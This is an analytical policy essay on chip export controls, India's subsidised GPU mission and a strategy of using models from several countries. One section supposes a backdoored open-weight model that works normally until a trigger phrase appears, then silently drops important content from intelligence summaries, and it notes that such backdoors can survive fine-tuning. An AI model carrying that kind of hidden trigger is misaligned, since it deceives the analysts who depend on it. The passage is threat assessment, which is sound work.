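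DeepSeek is poor evidence for this, because it had plenty of American compute. Kotasthane himself writes in his notes that it trained its models on hardware equivalent to the H800. The H800 matched the H100 in computing performance but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that Chinese firms bought it "in droves". Sahu and Rao cite reports that DeepSeek used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to train its R1 model. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading recent Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

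If that is right, the first link failed, because the United States never fully denied China the chips. Kotasthane could reply that a policy this hard to enforce has failed either way. But the remedy depends on why the policy failed. Washington can respond to leaking chips by enforcing the rules better, as it is now trying to do with rented computing, but better enforcement is pointless if China can build equally good AI without the chips.

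Kotasthane still sees "limited strategic sense" in restricting the most advanced lithography machines. He doesn't elaborate, but this fits his evidence, since it is the part of the policy that has worked. ASML's machines are much harder to smuggle than chips and can't be rented over the internet. His colleague Goswami concludes in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that denial works only when cooperating countries control the supply and the target can neither adapt nor find other partners. Lithography comes closer to meeting those conditions than chips do.

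His opposition to chip restrictions has hardened. In July 2025 he told CNBC that restricting the most advanced chips might be justifiable. The Takshashila Institution published his answers as *Implications of H20 Sale Resumption to China*. The 2026 paper rejects chip restrictions without making that exception.

### The two feedback loops

The paper then argues that denying chips backfires, using a diagram of two reinforcing loops, cycles in which each change leads to more of the same.

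In the American feedback loop, the United States sells chips to China, and Chinese developers build on Nvidia's hardware and on CUDA, its software platform for programming GPUs. Their purchases pay for American research, which leads to better chips and more sales.

The other loop is in China, which works harder to replace American chips when Washington cuts off sales. As China runs more AI on its own hardware, it has more reason to continue, and American companies lose revenue that would have paid for research. Kotasthane thinks this loop sustains itself once it has begun. He concludes that the United States should have kept China dependent on American products, a strategy that *When the Chips Are Down* calls underrated. He argues that India can use Chinese open-weight models in either case, but that it also needs its main chip supplier to stay competitive and keen to sell.

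The April 2025 ban on H20 sales forced Nvidia to write down unsold stock by $5.5 billion, which is the damage to the American loop that Kotasthane describes. When Washington allowed sales again in July, he told CNBC that this would buy China time and give American companies some respite. He didn't expect China to replace Nvidia easily. He said Intel had beaten technically equal rivals because developers and manufacturers found its ecosystem too valuable to leave, and that CUDA gave Nvidia the same advantage.

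The respite lasted about a month. In August Beijing told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying the H20, and Nvidia asked its suppliers to suspend production. Beijing later resisted the H200 too, on a larger scale. This resistance supports Kotasthane's claim that the United States can't easily reverse the Chinese loop, but it also weakens his case for selling now, since Washington can't keep China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in.

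The diagram can't account for that refusal because it shows exports as depending only on American policy. It also shows China as a single actor, although Chinese companies and the Chinese government wanted different things. Reuters reported that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before Nvidia stopped shipping. Kotasthane was right that Chinese companies would still want Nvidia's chips, but they did not get to decide whether to buy them.

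The paper gives each link a plus or minus sign but doesn't estimate its strength. The link from Chinese sales to American research currently looks weak. Kress said the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect Nvidia's overall revenue, Technopolis News reports. When American AI companies are short of chips, those that China doesn't buy can go to other customers. The new rule on rented computing could have a larger effect. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.

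Ball dates China's push for a fully domestic chip industry to 2018 and 2019, when the first Trump administration acted against ZTE and Huawei. He argued in January 2025 that selling China more GPUs would not stop this push and might even help it. His dates support Kotasthane's view that denying China technology provokes it to develop substitutes, but they also mean that the 2022 controls on AI chips can't have started the Chinese loop. The controls may have sped it up, but the diagram doesn't show by how much.

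### Amodei's case for controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of denying China chips. He has compared selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In January 2025 he predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China had equally good AI, it could put more talent and money into military uses, and its industrial base might then give it a commanding lead in everything else. Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2026, describing one future in which the United States is well ahead by 2028 and another in which China has kept pace. It called for stronger efforts to keep restricted chips from Chinese labs. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in allowing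 them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes and attacks both texts in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken decades to change economies and armies, and that China is slow to adopt them. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, for instance. Ding says little about the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which could make it spread faster than electricity did.

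Much of the disagreement depends on timing. If AI transforms military power within a few years, delaying China by two or three years could be very valuable, even if China ends up with its own chip industry. But if the transformation takes decades, the United States has traded its leverage over China for a temporary lead. Ding makes this point himself, and it applies equally to Kotasthane's loops, which take years to develop.

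The May 2025 article assumed that progress was slowing. It described the latest American models as impressive but "not a drastic step change", and expected attention to shift from training models to running them, which needs less advanced chips. But progress has not slowed. By April 2026 Anthropic had held back the public release of a model, Mythos, because it was so good at finding ways to attack software. Faster progress strengthens Amodei's case, because each month of delay is worth more.

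### The compute gap and the model gap

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The national gap is smaller but still wide. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*.

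The gap between models is much narrower. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, and notes that it narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls.

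Both sets of figures can be right. Benchmarks test how good a country's best model is, while compute also limits how many copies of that model it can run and how many experiments its researchers can do. The controls appear to have limited the scale of China's AI more than the quality of its best models. This supports Kotasthane's view of Chinese models, but he judges AI capability mostly by the best ones and so understates what the controls have achieved. Epoch AI's findings also weaken his point about electricity. China has abundant power, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

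Raschka's three-month estimate may understate the American lead, because his comparison leaves out models that companies have not released. If Chinese labs have been training on American chips abroad, the comparison also can't show what they could do without those chips. The November 2026 rule may test this. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If the rule cuts off that access and Chinese models stay about three months behind, Kotasthane will have much better evidence that the last link is broken.

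## Compute, AI models and regulation in India

India has far less computing power than the United States or China, and its government has tried to narrow the gap with subsidies. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.3 billion) for shared GPUs, datasets, Indian AI models and start-ups. It set aside about ₹4,568 crore of this for compute and aimed for at least 10,000 GPUs, according to *Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024). Even then, some people in the industry doubted that India had enough demand to keep the chips in use.

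Under the scheme, private companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta bid to supply GPU time. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for it through a government portal. The winning bids average about ₹115 per GPU hour, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100 (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Users pay about ₹65 (Singh, *India's AI compute race*, 2026), and the government pays the rest. Arssh Kumar, writing in the newspaper *Rising Kashmir*, compares this with two to four dollars for an H100 on Amazon's cloud. He adds that companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) pay nothing.

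The mission had about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, and Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* gives the next target as 100,000 by the end of 2026. But most of the chips have been idle. According to veda.ng, citing a report in The Economic Times, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. In August 2026 the government said it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The mission's 38,000 GPUs could deliver that in about ten days, although the approved total may leave out the companies training the largest models.

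telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) blames slow installation, slow allocation and users who cannot afford even the subsidised price. Singh's interviewees also complained about a seven-day limit on leases, which is awkward for a company whose training run takes eight. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore agreed to let suppliers sell computing time abroad at commercial rates.

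The Indian government is adding another 10,000 GPUs. This time it will buy five years of their use in advance and allocate the hours as people apply, which shifts the cost of idle chips from suppliers to taxpayers.

### India as a "consumer-integrator"

In his April 2026 paper for the Takshashila Institution, Kotasthane argues that India should worry less about owning every part of AI and more about having reliable access to it. The paper uses the description of AI by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications.

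India is short of energy. It uses less per person than most large economies, and Kotasthane blames electricity regulation for holding back new supply. India therefore cannot make up for weaker chips by running more of them, as China does.

India has chip engineers but owns little of the intellectual property in chips. When the government announced its subsidy for chip design, it estimated that Indian-owned design companies together earned less than ₹150 crore a year. Indian engineers have also trained on Nvidia's CUDA. Kotasthane distinguishes between having access to a technology and owning it. CUDA skills get Indian engineers jobs anywhere, but they also tie India's AI software to one foreign company.

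Infrastructure means data centres and the land, power, cooling and networks they need. Kotasthane puts India's data centre capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of what China or the United States has. India's heat makes cooling harder, and land purchases and construction are delayed.

Kotasthane is more hopeful about AI models. In March 2026 the Indian start-up Sarvam AI released an open-weight model with 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the mission's GPUs and focused on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. He accepts that it does not match the best models in the world, but thinks it shows that India can build its own models for particular purposes.

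India is strongest in the application layer of AI. Its IT services companies have spent three decades fitting other people's software into large organisations, and Kotasthane expects much of the money in AI to come from similar work. He concludes that India is a "consumer-integrator", a country that imports chips and models and builds them into services. He does not regard this as a weak position, since India's IT industry grew rich from it.

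But those companies earned much of their money by supplying programmers, and AI now does a growing share of the programming. AI could give them more to sell, or their clients could use it to do the work themselves. Kotasthane's paper does not cover the second possibility, which could damage the layer where India is strongest even if the country gets all the chips and models it wants.

### Fewer government GPUs and less CUDA

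Kotasthane's first recommendation is to spread the use of AI through Indian industry and public services. The government already calls its strategy "AI diffusion", but about 44 per cent of the money for India's AI mission goes to compute. Sahdev (2026) reports in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that Kotasthane's colleague Bharath Reddy found that the other parts of the mission appear to get little funding attention.

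Kotasthane and three co-authors questioned the spending on GPUs in a May 2025 article for the Takshashila Institution. They argued that once Washington had dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, Indian companies could buy all the chips they needed, so the government could turn to other priorities. The idle GPUs support their conclusion, but their reasoning is incomplete because the mission exists partly to make compute cheap. A university that is allowed to buy an H100 still might not be able to afford it.

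Sarvam's model, Kotasthane's best example of Indian AI, is also a problem for this proposal because it exists thanks to GPUs the government supplied. A smaller programme could resolve the conflict by reserving compute for a few serious model builders and dropping the large general pool. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY made a similar suggestion to Singh, arguing that spreading GPUs thinly wastes them because the best models need so many at once.

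Kotasthane wants firm commitments from Washington, through Pax Silica, on the compute that India will keep importing. He wants them to cover cloud capacity and access to models as well as chips. He points out that membership alone does not guarantee India any particular quantity or price.

He also wants the IndiaAI Mission to pay for open-source software that makes it easier to switch chips. Most AI developers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which relies on CUDA to run them on Nvidia's chips. The software would sit underneath PyTorch and translate the same program for whichever chip is available. Existing projects, such as Apache's TVM and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, already do part of this. Kotasthane thinks India could support such work for far less than it spends on chip factories.

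The mission could start with the chips it already offers. Business Standard's examples include AMD's MI300X at ₹168 an hour and Intel's Gaudi 2 at ₹57. If Indian developers could easily move their work to Intel's chip, its price would give some of them a good reason to try it.

This is a sensible way to depend less on Nvidia, but it does much less to reduce dependence on the US government. AMD and Intel are American too, so Washington can restrict their chips under the same rules. Kotasthane rules out Huawei, the main non-American alternative, on security grounds. The software would protect India from US restrictions only if someone outside the US and China built a competitive chip.

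In November 2026, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said India aimed to have its own GPU within about two years, according to Prokerala's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). Kotasthane also wants public money for Indian firms designing AI chips, although he and his co-authors thought in 2025 that India was very unlikely to develop such an industry quickly on its own. Even a good Indian design would need a foreign fab, since the one at Dholera will start with technology decades too old to make it.

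### Which model for which job

Kotasthane calls his approach "model pluralism". He thinks India should use American models where they are best, Chinese open-weight models where they are useful, and Indian ones where depending on anyone else would be too risky.

Under Kotasthane's plan, an online shop that wants a customer-service assistant in Hindi and Tamil could download a Chinese model such as Qwen and run it on servers in India, so customers' messages would not have to leave the country. It could then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as the shop's past conversations with customers. Kotasthane thinks this deals with the main security concerns for commercial use, because fine-tuning can correct bad behaviour, override Chinese censorship and adapt the answers to India. If an American model did the job better, the shop could pay for that instead.

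Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model to summarise intercepted messages about Chinese troop movements. Someone with access to the model's training could have planted a backdoor that lets it work normally until a certain phrase appears, then makes it leave out anything important. The agency could test the model for months without trying that phrase, and it cannot audit the original training data. Kotasthane also cites research showing that some backdoors survive fine-tuning. He would therefore rule out Qwen, however well it performed. The agency could use Sarvam's model, or fine-tune another "reliable" open-weight model, on computers that India controls. He applies the same standard to defence and critical infrastructure.

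Kotasthane seems to consider a model "reliable" if no adversary could have interfered with its training. That is reasonable, but it means trusting the United States with some of India's most sensitive work. India cannot audit the training data of an American open-weight model either, and fine-tuning is no better at removing an American backdoor. A model trained from scratch in India does not require this trust, but it is less capable.

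The boundary between commercial and critical use is also less clear than it looks in the example. A software company might use a Chinese model to write code and then sell that code to a power utility. The company is an ordinary commercial user, but a flaw the model planted in the code could end up in the grid.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees took a harder line on Chinese open-weight models. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the growing use of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. But they proposed barring the models only from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which is close to Kotasthane's own position.

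Their point about removal is the more serious objection to his plan. Model pluralism is only useful if companies can change models when they need to, and a company that has spent two years building its products around Qwen may find switching slow and expensive. The proposed ban could also affect IT, India's strongest industry. If it became law, Indian IT companies would probably have to keep Chinese models out of their work on American federal contracts.

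Kotasthane also assumes that Chinese companies will keep giving their models away. But in his May 2026 newsletter, he discussed how China's economic planning agency had stopped Meta from buying the AI company Manus, which he took as a sign that Beijing now treats AI companies as national assets. If he is right, Beijing could decide that their best models are too valuable to publish. India would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would soon be out of date.

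### Bhandari's case for building

Konark Bhandari of the think tank Carnegie India does not believe that India can count on access to other countries' AI. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) criticizes the widespread view that India should concentrate on applications, saying it rests on a comfortable assumption that chips and models will always be for sale. He does not mention Kotasthane.

His best evidence is about access to AI models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access to about forty organisations, none of them Indian. All were American except Britain's AI Safety Institute. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to another model, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Bhandari notes that this departed from the Commerce Department's usual guidance and that American export controls had until then targeted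 advanced chips.

The Fable order supports part of Kotasthane's plan and undermines another part. He had asked for guaranteed access to models as well as chips two months before reports of the restrictions appeared in June, and a company that keeps a Chinese or Indian model ready has something to fall back on. But his advice to use American models where they are best now carries a risk that his paper mainly associated with chips. If US policy changes, a data centre can keep running the GPUs it already has, but a service that depends on an American company's model can stop working the same day.

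The restriction does not seem to have become permanent for the whole Fable line. Anthropic described the restricted model's successor as generally available in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Even so, an Indian company would be unwise to build anything essential on a single American model.

Bhandari argues that India should make something the rest of the world needs. His example is ASML, which in the 1990s was a distant third in lithography behind Nikon and Canon. It worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography when success looked doubtful, with partners such as the lens maker Zeiss, and became the only supplier of the machines. For India, he suggests advanced packaging, which puts memory and processors very close together so that data moves between them faster. The chips sit on a connecting layer called an interposer, which a factory can make with 65-nanometre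 technology. He thinks India could easily build such a factory and that American export controls would mostly not affect it.

Kotasthane is too generous to the chip programme he holds up as a model. He praises the Dholera fab for signing an agreement with ASML, but the fab is not due to start commercial production until 2028. One successful company is also weak evidence of how often such bets succeed. A packaging plant would not have restored anyone's access to Fable 5 that summer.

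But Bhandari has found a real gap in Kotasthane's plan. Kotasthane wants India to negotiate guaranteed access, and India needs something to offer in return. He hopes applications and India's chip engineers will provide leverage, but an Indian government could not easily withhold either. A component that American AI companies could not get elsewhere would give India much more leverage, although Kotasthane's own view of chokepoints suggests that this leverage would shrink once India threatened to use it. India could reasonably follow both plans, keeping several models available now and spending the next decade trying to become harder to cut off.

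### Mythos and the nuclear comparison

Anthropic delayed releasing Mythos, which gave American companies time to repair their systems first. Supporters of chip controls took the model's hacking ability as proof that China must not be allowed to build one like it before the United States does. In both the April paper and the May newsletter, Kotasthane gives three reasons for disagreeing.

He thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology that countries like India should want to be widely available. Treating it like a bomb leads governments to think they must build it first and then keep it from everyone else. He also objects to the assumption that China would use such a model to attack while the United States would use it only to defend, since both have carried out offensive cyber operations. He thinks the underlying problem is that neither country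 has credible rules for how AI may be used.

His last reason concerns India most directly. If a model can find thousands of unpatched flaws in common software, every country running that software is exposed, no matter who trained the model. India should therefore improve its defences and patch its systems faster, whatever happens to chip exports.

Kotasthane also argues that Mythos would not change the balance of power because "other companies will get there soon". His one example is a launch by the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. Better evidence came in October 2026, when Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. At that rate, an open-weight model as capable as the April version of Mythos would arrive in October or November. "Soon" therefore looks about right,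 although this is an extrapolation and the estimate does not show that any particular model has matched Mythos.

The six-month lead may still have been important, because that is long enough to break into a great many systems or to repair them. Anthropic's chosen partners, none of them Indian, got a head start on repairs. When open-weight models catch up, criminals and hostile governments will be able to download them as easily as Indian start-ups can.

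This makes Kotasthane's advice on defence more urgent, but it is hard to reconcile with his recommendation that India resist joining any coalition that would restrict the release of open-weight models. He argues that such restrictions would reduce India's options, but does not say whether his recommendation should still apply to a model that can hack into hospitals and power stations. A government could support open release in general and still want the most dangerous models tested, or held back for a few months while people repair their software. Such a rule would be one example of the governance he says is missing, but he proposes none in either text. Both texts are about people misusing AI, and he does not discuss the concern that AI systems might escape their developers' control.

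### The March 2024 advisory

India's government had already tried to decide which AI models the public could use. On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, MeitY issued an advisory telling online platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". Platforms also had to label AI-generated material that could mislead people, and to report back to the ministry within 15 days.

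The advisory followed a row over Google's Gemini. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, had said that the model broke Indian law with its answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist (Sinha, 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*). Start-ups protested that only large companies could afford to wait for official approval. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on social media that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms", and presented permission as a kind of insurance against liability for a model's output.

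Sinha also found this unclear. An advisory can explain existing law but has no legal force of its own, and this one cited no law that let the ministry require companies to get permission. It also did not define "unreliable", so companies could not tell which of their products it covered.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the requirements for permission and a report but kept the labels for unreliable models, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also warned that users, as well as platforms, could face prosecution. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) took the quick reversal as evidence that the government could adapt. That reading is generous, since the ministry was correcting a mistake it could have avoided by asking the industry first. Kotasthane's newsletter, *Anticipating the Unintended*, contains no known response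 to the advisory.
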